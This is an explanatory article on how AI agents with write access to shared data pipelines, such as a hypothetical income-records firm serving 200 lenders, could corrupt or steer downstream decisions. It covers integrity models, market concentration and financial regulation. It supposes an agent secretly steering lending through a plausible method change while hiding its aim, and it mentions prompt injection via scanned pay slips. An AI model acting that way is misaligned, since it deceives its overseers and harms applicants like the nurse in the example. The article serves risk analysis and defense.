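# AI influence through shared data-processing infrastructure

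## What shared data pipelines are and what can go wrong in them

A data pipeline is the series of steps that collects, cleans, combines and stores data and delivers it to users. Many organizations leave most of these steps to a shared processor, which is a firm, public body or service whose processed data many separate organizations use. An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, with little or no human approval of each step. The concern is that an agent might be able to change the data at a shared processor and so affect every organization where people act on that data, without dealing with those organizations directly.

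### One income record

A hypothetical firm standardizes income records for 200 lenders. Employers and banks send it pay data in dozens of formats, and the lenders want a single monthly income figure for each applicant, all in the same format. One applicant, Ana, is a nurse. A hospital pays her $2,400 every two weeks, and over the past year she also earned $6,000 from weekend shifts through a staffing agency.

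Ana's record starts with collection. The hospital's payroll file arrives overnight as a table, but the agency sends a scanned document, so a program has to read the figures off the page. The firm then cleans the data by converting all pay to monthly amounts and removing rows that look impossible. Ana's twenty-six hospital payments of $2,400 make $62,400 a year, or $5,200 a month, and her agency shifts add an average of $500 a month. The last step is matching. The agency has Ana under an old surname and an old address, so a rule has to decide whether the two rows belong to one person. A rule that is too strict leaves the $500 a month out of her record, while one that is too loose adds another nurse's wages to it.

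After matching, the firm scores the record for how steady the income looks, stores the result in a master table, and sends it to the lenders that have asked for it. Ana's lender receives a monthly income figure of $5,700. If it allows debt payments of up to 40% of monthly income, she gets the mortgage she wants, which would cost $2,240 a month, or 39.3% of that income.

An AI agent could have write access at any of these steps, meaning permission to change the data or the code and settings that produce it. An agent that can edit the cleaning program can change the recorded income of everyone who is paid every two weeks by altering one line, without editing Ana's row directly.

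Products that do such work already exist. In *Data Agents*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) sort them into six levels, from 0 to 5, by how much people leave to the system. At level 1, the system only makes suggestions, and a person carries them out. At level 2, it works directly in the database, cleaning and transforming records and adjusting to the results, inside a pipeline that people designed. At level 3, it also designs the pipeline, under supervision. Luo and colleagues describe several research systems and commercial products, including tools from Google, Snowflake and Databricks, as partway to level 3. In February 2026, they called levels 4 and 5, where nobody supervises, speculative. They also say this work differs from most of what AI agents do because an error in a pipeline can pass silently through later stages and grow, whereas an error in an ordinary answer tends to stay in that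 answer.

How much a firm hands over depends on the product and its settings. According to Google Cloud's *Use the Data Engineering Agent to build and modify data pipelines*, Google's agent writes and edits pipeline code from plain-language requests, but a person has to review the code and then run or schedule it. Users can let the agent go ahead with a plan without waiting for their approval, but it still cannot run the pipeline. They can also keep standing instructions in a text file that many pipelines can load. One of Google's sample instructions, written for a video game, is to filter out player actions that used more "mana" than the player could have had. A similar instruction in the income firm's file, to drop weekend earnings as anomalies, would take $500 a month from Ana and from everyone like her. The agent can also build steps in which a language model extracts fields from documents,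 scores records or sorts them into categories. Once such a step runs on a schedule, the model's output goes into the table and probably nobody looks at the individual rows.

Organizations grant agents this access to save labor. According to VentureBeat, a technology news site, Google's agent connects to sources, builds and loads tables, finds the keys that join them, and cleans the contents. Engineers would otherwise write that code by hand and then maintain it for years. The site also reported research in which 77% of data engineers had heavier workloads despite AI, and included a warning that an agent without proper controls "could unintentionally corrupt datasets". *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025), a framework for organizations that deploy agents, lists roles with more permissions than the job needs among the risks. The income firm could easily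 end up with such a role, because an agent that repairs broken loads overnight needs broad permissions, and once the repairs work, nobody has much reason to narrow them.

### What integrity means

The three traditional aims of computer security are confidentiality, availability and integrity. *Data Integrity* (Cawthra, Ekstrom and colleagues, 2020), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the official definitions. Confidentiality means preserving the limits on who may see information, availability means that people can get at it reliably and in time, and integrity means guarding against its improper modification or destruction. If a stranger reads Ana's record, confidentiality has failed. If the nightly file never reaches the lender, availability has failed. If the file arrives on time but wrongly gives her income as $5,300, integrity has failed, and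 the lender may not know.

Controls that protect secrecy do little to protect data from corruption. Purdue University's lecture slides *Integrity* note that a program cannot leak a secret it has never read, but it can introduce bad data without reading anything. So an agent may still corrupt a firm's data even if the firm carefully restricts what the agent can read.

In *The Age of Integrity*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier (2025) distinguishes a narrow and a broad sense of data integrity. In the narrow sense, it means that nobody has tampered with data in storage or in transit. Schneier's examples of tampering are altering bank balances, removing entries from criminal records, and murdering someone by deleting an allergy from their medical file. In the broad sense, integrity means that data are correct from the moment of collection, through every use and transformation, until deletion.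 Under this definition, honest mistakes are also integrity failures. So is a system that cannot guarantee its data are accurate, even if nobody has exploited the weakness, just as a website that exposes personal data has breached privacy even if nobody looked at the data.

A second essay from the same year, Schneier's *The AI Agents of Tomorrow Need Data Integrity*, sorts failures of integrity in the broad sense by whether they occur in input, processing, storage, or the context of use. A failure in the context of use occurs when someone uses accurate data in a way that violates the expectations people had when they provided it, as when a smart speaker builds advertising profiles from family conversations.

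This reference uses "integrity" to mean that data are correct and have undergone only authorized and proper changes. Authorization alone is too weak a test. Cawthra and colleagues also describe data integrity as the absence of unauthorized alteration, but an agent with write access is authorized. If it used its valid permissions to cut Ana's recorded income by $400, the data would still meet that description. So the test also needs a definition of "proper", and two old models of computer security give competing accounts of it.

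### Biba, and Clark and Wilson

*Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), Kenneth Biba's MITRE report for the US Air Force, starts from a problem very similar to that of a shared processor. Biba imagined a database of interstate transport routes used by many unimportant programs and also by the logistics programs the country would rely on in an emergency. Everyone should be able to read it, but almost no one should be able to change it. The secrecy rules of the time could not express both requirements because they assigned each file a single level.

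Biba's answer was to give every program and every piece of data x an integrity level, *il*(x), separate from its secrecy level. Under the strict version of the policy, a program *s* may not write to data more trusted than itself, so it may change data *o* only if *il*(o) ≤ *il*(s). It also may not read data less trusted than itself, so it may read *o* only if *il*(s) ≤ *il*(o). (A third rule stops a program from calling on a more trusted one.) Suppose that information travels from o₁ to o₂ through a program s. The reading rule gives *il*(s) ≤ *il*(o₁), and the writing rule gives *il*(o₂) ≤ *il*(s), so *il*(o₂) ≤ *il*(o₁). The same reasoning applies to each step in a chain of any length, so low-trust information can never end up in high-trust data.

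The ban on reading guards against what Biba called indirect sabotage, in which an attacker gives someone bad data or a bad routine and the victim does the damage by using it. In direct sabotage, the attacker writes to the victim's protected database. Biba compared the direct kind to a knife and the indirect kind to poison in food. An agent that falsifies the income firm's master table sabotages the firm directly and 200 lenders indirectly, without having to get past the lenders' own access controls.

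Applied strictly, though, the policy would shut down the income firm, whose business is to read untrusted material, such as a scanned pay slip, and turn it into trusted records. Biba considered looser versions. In one, a program's trust level drops to that of the least trusted material it has read. Biba admitted that this has "rather disagreeable behavior", since the program can gradually lose the permissions it needs to do its work. In another, programs may read anything but are responsible for checking it. Real pipelines have to work more or less in that last way, so the cleaning step has to be trustworthy. If an AI agent does the cleaning, somebody can hide instructions in the pay slip and the agent may follow them. Schneier counts this attack, known as prompt injection, as an integrity violation because the model cannot tell legitimate data from malicious commands.

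Biba also left out the threat that matters most here, a component that is itself malicious "or, more likely, incorrect." The policies protect a system from outsiders and assume that someone has already verified that the system behaves properly. Biba's report leaves that check to program verification. An AI agent that cleans data could be such a component, and nobody can currently verify its behavior in the way Biba had in mind.

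Ten years later, Clark and Wilson (1987), of MIT and the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, took a model from business instead. In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, they observed that most discussion of computer security was about disclosure, while businesses that process data to control their assets care first about integrity. The policy they proposed drew enough interest for a workshop that October. The proceedings, NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, summarize the policy as separation of duties, well-formed transactions and an audit trail. A well-formed transaction is a change made through an approved program that takes the data from one valid state to another, so nobody edits the table by hand. Separation of duties means that no one can both make a change and approve it. The audit trail is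 a log that lets someone reconstruct who did what.

Bookkeepers will recognize this approach, which suits a pipeline better than Biba's levels do because it allows for programs that turn doubtful input into good records. Google's arrangement separates duties by having the agent write the code and a person review and run it. How much protection this gives depends on what the reviewer notices. The agent also checks its own code, but Google Cloud's *Data Engineering Agent overview* describes a check for compilation errors, which would not catch a formula that multiplies Ana's pay by 24 instead of 26. If the firm saves more labor by giving the review to a second copy of the same model, the duties are still split between two accounts, but the second copy may miss the first one's mistakes.

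### Outages, visible errors, silent corruption and steering

What happens when a pipeline fails depends largely on whether anyone downstream can tell.

In an outage, the lenders receive nothing, which is expensive, and people notice within minutes. An integrity failure can cause an outage. Schneier cites the morning in 2023 when a corrupted database file led the US Federal Aviation Administration to halt all departing flights, which at least kept them from flying on bad data.

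A visible error is a wrong value that looks wrong. If Ana's income arrives as minus $5,700, or as $57 million, any sensible lender's software will reject it. Engineers write checks to catch such errors. In an example in Google's manual, the agent adds checks to a table of products to ensure that no identifier is missing or duplicated and no retail price is below cost. Checks like these catch impossible values but miss false values that look plausible.

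Silent corruption is a change that makes data wrong but leaves them looking valid, so nothing raises an alarm. Suppose someone at the income firm reads "every two weeks" as "twice a month". Ana's hospital pay is then counted as 24 payments a year, or $4,800 a month, and her total falls from $5,700 to $5,300. The new total looks normal, but the mortgage would now take 42.3% of her income, so the lender turns her down. The same error hits every applicant on the same pay schedule, at every lender, on the same night. Schneier's list of past failures includes a similar error. Lockheed Martin's software calculated thrust in pound-seconds, but NASA's navigation software was written to take newton-seconds, and the $328 million Mars Climate Orbiter burned up in 1999.

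Steering is changing data to move other people's decisions in a chosen direction. Cawthra and colleagues make roughly this distinction when they contrast ransomware, which makes data unusable, with attacks that "steer organizations" toward bad decisions. With steering, the lender could receive the same $5,300, but because someone, or some agent, wanted Ana and people like her to fail the 40% test.

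The lender cannot tell steering from silent corruption by looking at the record, and often not by looking at the pattern either, since honest mistakes also affect particular groups. An agent needs only write access to corrupt data, but to steer lenders it must also know or guess how they will respond. Ana's refusal depended on a 40% rule and on her mortgage happening to fall just below that limit. If the house had been cheaper, the missing $400 would not have changed the decision. The report later considers whether an agent could steer many organizations at once and keep doing so.

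### Hard cases

In some situations the definitions pull apart.

Stale data are the mildest problem. Suppose the staffing agency closes in March and Ana's weekend income stops, but the firm goes on delivering $5,700 until May. Nobody has altered the data, so their integrity is intact in the narrow sense. *Web 3.0 Requires Data Integrity* would still count this as a failure, because its definition of integrity includes accuracy and completeness over time. Schneier's example is the 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada, which affected 55 million people and which the 2025 essay traces to a control-room process that failed to refresh. The sensible test seems to be what the firm claims. "$5,700 as of February 28" remains true, but "$5,700" presented as Ana's current income is false from March onward. An agent could exert influence just by delaying updates about chosen people, and every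 number it delivered would once have been correct.

A rounding rule that favors one side is harder to judge. Suppose the firm rounds monthly income down to the nearest $250. Ana's $5,700 becomes $5,500, her mortgage would now take 40.7% of it, and she is over the limit. If incomes are spread evenly, the rule lowers the average applicant's recorded income by about $125 a month. These errors all run the same way and never cancel out, whereas errors from rounding to the nearest $250 in either direction would. Yet the firm may have documented the rule and applied it to everyone alike. Biba was explicit that integrity means keeping to a standard and implies no judgment about whether the standard is good, so by his definition the rounded data have integrity. That conclusion seems right if the firm has told its lenders about the rule, and any objection is then to the rule's fairness. If the firm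 has not told them, the lenders mistake a biased figure for an unbiased one, and the data are not correct for the way they use them.

An agent can also propose a defensible change for a hidden reason. The income firm averages irregular earnings over twelve months. An agent proposes twenty-four, explaining in writing that a longer window gives a steadier measure, which is true. Ana began her weekend shifts only a year ago, so her $6,000 now counts as $250 a month. Her income drops to $5,450, the mortgage comes to 41.1% of it, and the lender refuses. In this example, the agent's actual aim was to reduce lending to agency workers. Yet every record is accurate under the new method. An authorized person reviewed the change, an approved program made it, and the log is complete, so the data satisfy both the Clark-Wilson and Biba integrity models. Checksums can show that data are unaltered, and provenance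 records can show where they came from, but neither would reveal a problem here.

This is still steering by the definition above, although integrity is arguably intact. The definition also covers people who steer openly, such as a regulator that announces a stricter measure of income to make lenders more careful. The objection to the agent is that it concealed its aim, so the lenders could not reject the new measure or adjust for it. Any defense that relies on integrity alone therefore has a gap, because the only thing wrong with the change is the reason for it, and that reason appears nowhere in the data.

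### How this differs from poisoning training data

Data poisoning, in which an attacker plants crafted or false examples in the data an AI model learns from, is one instance of this problem. Schneier lists training data as one target of integrity attacks, along with the model, its inputs, its outputs and the feedback that flows back into it. If one of the 200 lenders trains a credit model on the income firm's records, an agent that falsifies those records has poisoned the model, and the damage may remain after the table is corrected. But the false records can also mislead the other lenders, even if they use no model. A loan officer with a calculator who receives $5,300 instead of $5,700 will turn Ana down that same morning.

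## How many organizations come to depend on one data processor

Ana's income firm and its 200 lenders are invented. Real processors often have many more users, but the number of users only partly determines how much an agent inside one could do. A company that stores encrypted files for ten thousand banks may have less influence on what those banks believe than a company that sells a single figure to fifty of them.

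### Hosting, processing and content

Three layers of suppliers usually stand between the raw facts and the people who act on them. Hosting companies, the largest of which is Amazon Web Services (AWS), rent out storage and computing power. Processing companies supply the software that moves, cleans and combines data, including data warehouses, which are databases for analyzing very large tables. Content suppliers provide the finished facts, such as credit scores, market prices, identity checks, maps, weather forecasts and official statistics. The income firm is a content supplier. It might well keep its master table in a warehouse from a processing company such as Snowflake, whose software runs on machines owned by AWS, Microsoft or Google.

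An administrator at the hosting company, or an agent with an administrator's permissions, may be able to open and change the income firm's files. Encryption can remove most of that power. If the firm encrypts its master table before uploading it and keeps the key on its own premises, the host holds only scrambled bytes. The host can still delete them, refuse to deliver them, or return last month's copy as if it were today's, but it cannot change Ana's $5,700 to $5,300. Altering the bytes without the key produces nonsense, or an error message if the encryption method checks for tampering, as most modern methods do.

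This protection works much better for stored data than for data being processed. A cleaning program has to read the pay figures, so it needs the key, and it usually runs on the host's machines. Many firms also keep their keys in a service that the host operates. They can withdraw the key if they have a dispute with the host, but until then the host's systems decrypt the data. Chips that encrypt data in memory make processing safer, but still not as safe as storage.

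A processing company generally works on data it can read. If it changes how its tool converts pay periods, the results change for every customer that uses the conversion. The company may not know what its customers' columns mean, which makes it more useful to an attacker for corrupting their data than for steering their decisions. An AI agent that a customer installs inside the tool does not have this limitation. Google's pipeline agent, for instance, works from the customer's own instructions and table names.

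Content suppliers have the most direct control over what data means, because they decide what the figure is. Encryption doesn't protect customers from this, since they are paying for the supplier's own judgment. A supplier can also change every customer's data without editing any records, by revising a definition. Ana lost her mortgage because a supplier switched from a twelve-month to a twenty-four-month average.

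### Shares, users and substitutes

Market share is the easiest measure of dependence to find, but it can be very misleading. Haranas (2026) reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, using Synergy Research Group's data, that Amazon took 26% of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19%, Google 16%, and Alibaba and Oracle 4% each. The top three's combined share was 61%, down from 63% a year earlier (Synergy Research Group, *Cloud Market Share Trends*, 2025), because Amazon lost three points and newcomers such as SpaceX and Anthropic entered the top ten. The market grew by 55% over the same year, to $168 billion a quarter.

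Competition authorities often measure market concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly and close to zero for a market of tiny firms. The cloud shares that Haranas listed give about 1,360. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800, so by this test hosting is moderately concentrated.

A supplier with only about a quarter of world spending can reach nearly every large bank in a country, because big customers buy from several hosts at once. *Cyber Vulnerabilities at Large US Financial Institutions and Their Third-Party Service Providers* (Chang, Dice and colleagues, 2025) covers the 100 largest US banks and the 100 largest other financial companies. AWS, Microsoft's Azure cloud and its Exchange email service, the network company Cloudflare, and DigiCert, which issues the certificates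 that let a browser recognize a genuine website, each had connections to at least 95 companies in each group. Some of these connections are probably slight, since a bank that runs one minor website on AWS would presumably count.

Spending is also a poor guide to which layer a company is in. Snowflake and Databricks, a similar firm, each have about 1% of the cloud market in Synergy's figures, but their platforms hold the tables that customers use to make decisions. If the concern is wrong data, that 1% may matter more than several percentage points of the market spent on plain storage.

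American credit reporting is the standard example of a concentrated market at the content layer. Three national bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, hold files on most adults in the United States, and thousands of lenders send them data and buy reports from them. If the three were of equal size, the sum of their squared market shares would be about 3,330, well over twice the figure for cloud hosting. The market for financial data is similarly concentrated. Bloomberg and LSEG Data and Risk, the data arm of the London Stock Exchange Group, sell prices and reference data to much of the industry, and EU regulators have designated both as critical.

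Indirect users are harder to count. Each of Ana's 200 lenders has a contract with the income firm, but none has one with the firm's warehouse company, and the investors who later buy the mortgages may never have heard of either. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a study with Microsoft funding, argue that in a supply chain for AI no single participant can see how the whole thing works. Data pipelines seem to have the same problem. The European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) gives an example from banking, where many small institutions in one group run on the same infrastructure and a single failure can produce dozens of incident reports. (The Authorities are the EU's three supervisory agencies for banks, for insurers and pension funds, and for securities markets. ICT stands for information and communication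 technology.)

This dependence matters more the longer users would need to switch. A lender that discovers errors in the income firm's data might go back to collecting pay slips within days. Moving a bank's systems to another host can take many months. Official statistics are the hardest to replace, because contracts and laws that refer to a country's consumer price index usually mean one particular index, and users can't buy another with the same standing.

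Recent outages have revealed some of the less visible users of shared infrastructure. In October 2025 an automated program at AWS emptied the address record for a database service in northern Virginia. Software that needed the database could no longer find it, and services ranging from Snapchat to British banks failed for hours. The following month a permissions change in a Cloudflare database doubled the size of a file that the company distributes across its network. The file exceeded the size limit of the software that read it, so the software crashed and large parts of the web became unreachable.

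Both outages began as data errors, as did the 2008 failure of Amazon's storage service. Automated systems wrote incorrect data into a shared record, and other systems picked it up. People noticed the errors because they were crude enough to stop the downstream software from working. A plausible but wrong entry could presumably have spread just as widely.

### Why a common source matters

Suppose that *n* lenders each hold a figure for the typical applicant's income, and that each figure is wrong by some amount. The errors are zero on average and have variance *s*², so *s* is the typical size of an error. Let *r* be the correlation between any two lenders' errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. To get the variance of the average error, one adds the *n* variances and the *n*(*n*−1) covariances, each equal to *rs*², and divides by *n*²:

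variance of the average error = [*ns*² + *n*(*n*−1)*rs*²] / *n*² = *s*²[*r* + (1−*r*)/*n*]

With 100 lenders and errors of about 10%, *n* = 100 and *s* = 10. If the lenders collect their data separately and *r* = 0, the variance is 100 × 0.01 = 1, and the standard deviation of the average error is only 1% because most mistakes cancel out. If the lenders share a source and *r* = 0.8, the variance is 100 × (0.8 + 0.002) = 80.2, and the standard deviation is about 9%.

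| Number of lenders | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 5.3 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 9.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 4.5 | 8.9 |

*Standard deviation of the average error, in percent, when each lender's own error has a standard deviation of 10%.*

Adding lenders shrinks only the term (1−*r*)/*n*, so the standard deviation can never fall below *s*√*r*, which is 8.9% here. One can read *r* as the share of each lender's error variance that comes from the common source. Even a modest share sets a floor, as the middle column shows.

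A wrong refusal matters less to Ana if she can try another lender. Suppose each lender has a 5% chance of wrongly finding that she earns too little. If three lenders check her income separately, all three will wrongly refuse her about once in 8,000 cases, compared with once in 20 if they all buy the same record.

The formula describes random errors, which can fall in either direction. Steering pushes the data in one direction, and its effect is simpler to calculate. An agent that subtracts $400 from each income in one lender's files lowers the average across 100 equally large lenders by $4. The same change in the shared table takes about the same effort and lowers the average by the full $400.

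The same formula also shows why lenders go on sharing a source. Suppose the income firm does careful work, so that its customers' errors are about 3% instead of the 10% they would manage alone. Each lender then has a good reason to sign the contract, but lending as a whole becomes more exposed to a single mistake. With *r* = 0.8, the average error across all 100 lenders has a standard deviation of 2.7%, compared with 1% when they worked separately. To bring that standard deviation back down to 1%, the shared source would have to be about nine times as accurate as the lenders' own checks.

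### What researchers have measured

Supervisors have only begun to measure this kind of dependence where AI is involved. *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) draws on a survey by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities. The Board surveyed its members early that year and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organization. It also interviewed authorities and met with financial firms, academics and AI suppliers. Many authorities ask firms whether they use outside AI products, but few ask how critical those products are, and only a few ask firms to rank the danger of herding when many of them use the same data and models. The Board found that generative AI appeared to play a limited part in critical functions at the time. The report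 shows that regulators had little information about this dependence as of October 2025, and it does not estimate how far an error in shared data would spread.

Chang and colleagues come closer to an estimate. They took security ratings from CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, and identified about 200 suppliers whose failure could hurt many financial firms at once. They then ran 50,000 simulations of the losses that 24 kinds of disaster would cause 100 banks and 100 other companies. In a destructive malware attack on a cloud provider, as many as 90 of the banks and 92 of the other companies suffered losses. At the 99.9th percentile, which only one simulation in a thousand exceeded, this scenario cost the banks $43.5 billion and the other companies $80.6 billion.

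The headline result is that losses from disasters at suppliers could be about 60 times those from routine incidents. That figure adds up the 99.9th percentile losses from the six worst scenarios, which are very unlikely to happen in the same year. The worst scenario for banks, a huge data theft at an e-commerce platform, comes to $83.9 billion, or about 24 times the routine figure of $3.5 billion. Median losses for banks were $200 million or less in all six scenarios. However, the simulations may understate the damage because they leave out losses that spread from one financial firm to another.

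The six worst scenarios for each group involve destructive malware, ransomware and stolen data, and business interruption drives most of the losses. None of them is silent corruption. The paper's tables have a row labeled "integrity", but it covers malware attacks. The closest thing to false data is a theft from an investment fund administrator, which affected up to 31 of the 100 nonbanks and mostly led to fraudulent transfers. Chang and colleagues remark that an interruption can sometimes help, because it keeps a problem from continuing unnoticed. Silent corruption has no such benefit, and a model that mainly prices downtime can't be used to estimate the cost of months of undetected errors.

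*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) is a more theoretical paper that deals with shared errors of any kind. It proves that when a large group of AI agents is built on the same underlying model, the shared model puts a floor under the group's expected shortfall (the average loss in the worst cases), and that adding more agents does not lower this floor. This is the floor *s*√*r* again, in a form better suited to rare disasters. The equations describe a shared AI model, but a shared income table would probably enter them in much the same way.

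They also distinguish accidents, such as a bad update, which happen at random, from attacks, where someone chooses the target. If an attacker gains more from a system with more users, and breaking in gets no harder, a shared system becomes a more attractive target as it grows. That seems right for data processors, and it would apply to a misaligned AI agent with ambitions beyond one company.

Nagaraj and Lee's policy conclusion is harder to apply to data processing. They argue that monitoring cannot remove the floor and that only limiting shared dependence in advance can. Their proof assumes that review cannot intercept an irreversible action, but many data errors are reversible for a while. If the lender discovers the mistake within a week, Ana can still get her mortgage. A trade at a false price, or a house sold to someone else in the meantime, fits the assumption better. The paper also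 uses illustrative numbers, so it shows that a floor exists but not how high it is.

The best count of actual events comes from the European Supervisory Authorities, which received 3,383 reports of major incidents in the EU's financial sector for 2025. Suppliers and other outside parties caused 29% of them. A third had effects across borders, and about 8% affected more than ten countries. But most qualified as major because of how long a service was down or how many clients and transactions they affected. Only 10% were cybersecurity incidents, and 31% of the attacks in those fell into a category that combines stolen data, altered data and identity theft. So deliberate alteration of data accounts for at most about 3% of the total, and probably much less.

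That small share is weak reassurance, because a firm can report only what it has noticed. Every customer notices downtime, but Ana's missing $400 might never appear in anyone's incident log. Still, the reports show some signs of data errors, since firms listed correcting or reconstructing affected data among their remedies. In February 2025, a storage fault stopped the euro area's main payment system for about ten hours. The operators switched to a second site and ran thorough integrity checks before reopening. The outage delayed some salary and pension payments.

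### Supervision of critical suppliers

The EU and the UK have begun to supervise technology suppliers directly. Previously, financial regulators mostly had to work through the banks that bought the services. The EU does so under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which took effect in January 2025 and requires financial firms to keep registers of their technology contracts. The European Supervisory Authorities (2025) said they used those registers to assess how important each supplier was to the financial system, whether it supported critical functions, and how easily customers could replace it.

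The European Supervisory Authorities' *List of designated CTPPs* (November 2025) names 19 critical third-party providers. They include the cloud arms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the data center companies Equinix and InterXion, software and consulting firms such as SAP and Accenture, and three telecom companies. Bloomberg and LSEG Data and Risk are the clear cases from the content layer. Snowflake, Databricks and the American credit bureaus are not on the list.

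People in the industry have doubted how much the list will achieve. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) reported in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that the list includes some EU subsidiaries, but that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited. A-Team Insight, a trade publication on financial technology, considered it more significant that disruptive incidents had come from suppliers not on the list. In autumn 2026, the same regulators still named external dependencies as a key vulnerability (European Banking Authority, *ESAs call for vigilance over external dependencies, cyber threats and private credit*, 2026).

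The UK moved later and chose fewer companies. In 2021 a Bank of England committee warned that growing reliance on a few suppliers could threaten financial stability without more direct oversight (quoted in HM Treasury, 2024). The first designations took effect on July 13, 2026, and cover Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, all of them hosts. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees them jointly with the Bank of England and the Prudential Regulation Authority. According to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026), this oversight is limited to the resilience of the services the companies provide to UK financial firms. The companies' duties extend to governance, risk management and their own supply chains, according to *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

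As written, both regimes cover wrong data as well as outages. DORA's definition of an incident includes harm to the integrity or authenticity of data. The FCA (2024) rules cover events that affect the "integrity or confidentiality of assets belonging to firms" when the supplier has access to those assets. If an agent at a cloud host altered a bank's stored accounts, that would seem to qualify under both.

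It is less clear whether the rules cover a content supplier that sends out its own wrong figures. The British wording refers to firms' assets, and a data vendor's price belongs to the vendor, so on a natural reading it falls outside that wording. The rules also cover serious disruption to a service, but a feed that arrives on time with plausible numbers has not obviously been disrupted. The question has little practical effect in the UK while every designated company is a host, but it matters more in the EU, where two data vendors are on the list. DORA's definition covers only events that compromise the security of network and information systems, and it is not clear that a bad formula applied by an authorized person would do that. The defensible change of method that hurt Ana almost certainly would not. Prices that serve as official benchmarks have their own rules, which lawmakers wrote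 after the manipulation of the LIBOR interest rate.

Reporting deadlines are another weakness. Under DORA, a financial firm must send its first report within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no more than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. These deadlines are strict for outages but have no effect on data corruption that nobody has noticed. Supervisors could ask content suppliers to prove regularly that samples of their data are accurate, which is a different duty from planning for downtime. Both regimes' published aims place little emphasis on such checks.

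### Whether smaller would be safer

Large suppliers can fairly answer these concerns by pointing out that they can afford security teams, backup sites and constant monitoring that a small lender could not. A market of 200 amateur income databases would also contain many more errors and give attackers many more ways to get in. The example with 3% and 10% errors illustrates the same point. A shared processor can therefore be the right choice for every one of its users even when it is dangerous for the system as a whole.

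Chang and colleagues offer some evidence against the claim that suppliers are better protected. By CyberCube's ratings, about 55% of the critical suppliers had the high-risk combination of weak security and heavy exposure to attack, compared with 42 of the 100 nonbanks and 27 of the 100 banks. A security engineer would naturally hesitate to rely heavily on that comparison, because the ratings are based mostly on what outsiders can observe, and a large company with many customers scores as more exposed for that reason alone. The ratings predict incidents, but they account for only about 1% of the variation in whether a firm has one in a given month.

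Splitting lenders among several data sources makes their average error less variable. If *k* independent sources each serve an equal share of the lenders, the variance of the average error becomes *s*²[*r*/*k* + (1−*r*)/*n*]. With the earlier numbers, going from one source to three lowers the standard deviation from about 9% to 5.2%. It does not lower the expected number of lenders with bad data. If every source has a 1% chance of corruption in a year, the chance that at least one is corrupted is almost three times as high with three sources, but each corrupted source reaches a third as many lenders. Splitting therefore limits the worst case and reduces what an attacker gains by breaking into a single source. It also leaves customers with more contracts, more copies of sensitive data and more accounts to guard.

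The benefit also depends on which layer the customer splits between vendors. Alexander (2026), in *EU clearing houses pressured to diversify cloud vendors*, reported that risk officers and regulators see technology concentration as a barrier to resilience. A clearing house stands between the buyer and the seller in a trade and guarantees that both get what they are owed. If it has two hosts, it can keep running when one of them fails, but if both hold the same wrong price table, it will use wrong prices whichever host it runs on. To protect itself against wrong data, it needs a second source of data and someone to compare the two.

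American mortgage lenders have long obtained a score from each of the three credit bureaus and used the middle one. If Ana's scores are 700, 705 and 710, taking 100 points off any one of them still leaves a middle score of at least 700. To lower the middle score much, an attacker would have to falsify data at two bureaus or find an error that a bank sent to all three. Lenders who buy a score from only one bureau, as many do for smaller loans, do not get this protection.

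Separate companies are also less independent than they look if they use the same tools. Three income firms with different owners and different hosts might all use agents built on one AI model to clean pay slips. If that model misreads "every two weeks" as "twice a month", all three will report $5,300 for Ana, and a lender that compares their reports will find no discrepancy.

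## Accidental errors in shared data and how far they spread

Official records describe three accidents with shared data in enough detail to trace each error from its source to its users. They are the failure of Amazon's storage service in 2008, a GPS timing error in 2016 and Equifax's miscalculated credit scores in 2022. All three began with a small technical fault and spread widely, but people noticed some much sooner than others.

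### Amazon's storage service, July 2008

Amazon's Simple Storage Service, or S3, stores files for other companies. Its servers constantly exchange messages about which machines are working, so they can route requests around broken ones. Each server passes what it learns to the next one it contacts, a method called a gossip protocol. According to Amazon Web Services' *Amazon S3 Availability Event* (2008), on the morning of July 20, 2008, a handful of these messages each contained a single wrong bit that left them readable but made the information in them false.

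A single wrong bit can matter a great deal. Ana's monthly income of 5,700 is 1011001000100 in binary. Changing the fourth digit from 1 to 0 makes it 5,188, an equally plausible income.

Amazon protected its customers' files with checksums, short values that almost certainly change if the data change by accident. It did not use checksums on the status messages, so servers accepted the false ones and passed them on. A server also had to finish exchanging these messages before it could handle a customer's request, and soon many servers were doing almost nothing else. Amazon had designed S3 to survive the loss of a whole data center, but the false information reached every data center in the United States and Europe.

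In Microsoft's *Confidence in the Cloud*, an engineer who had worked at Amazon recalled that Tandem Computers used to run important programs in pairs on separate machines, so that one could take over if the other crashed. Sometimes a program damaged its own data, copied the damage to its partner and crashed. The partner took over and soon crashed too. The pairs that copied the least data seemed to be the most resilient.

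Amazon's alarms went off at 8:40 a.m. Pacific time, and within ten minutes very few requests were succeeding. Engineers first tried reducing the load, which did not help. At 9:41 they traced the trouble to communication between servers, and at 10:32 they decided to shut down all of that communication. By 11:05 they had erased the status information, including the false part, but restarting was slow. Service returned to normal in Europe at 3:10 p.m. and in the United States at 4:58 p.m., more than eight hours after the first alarm.

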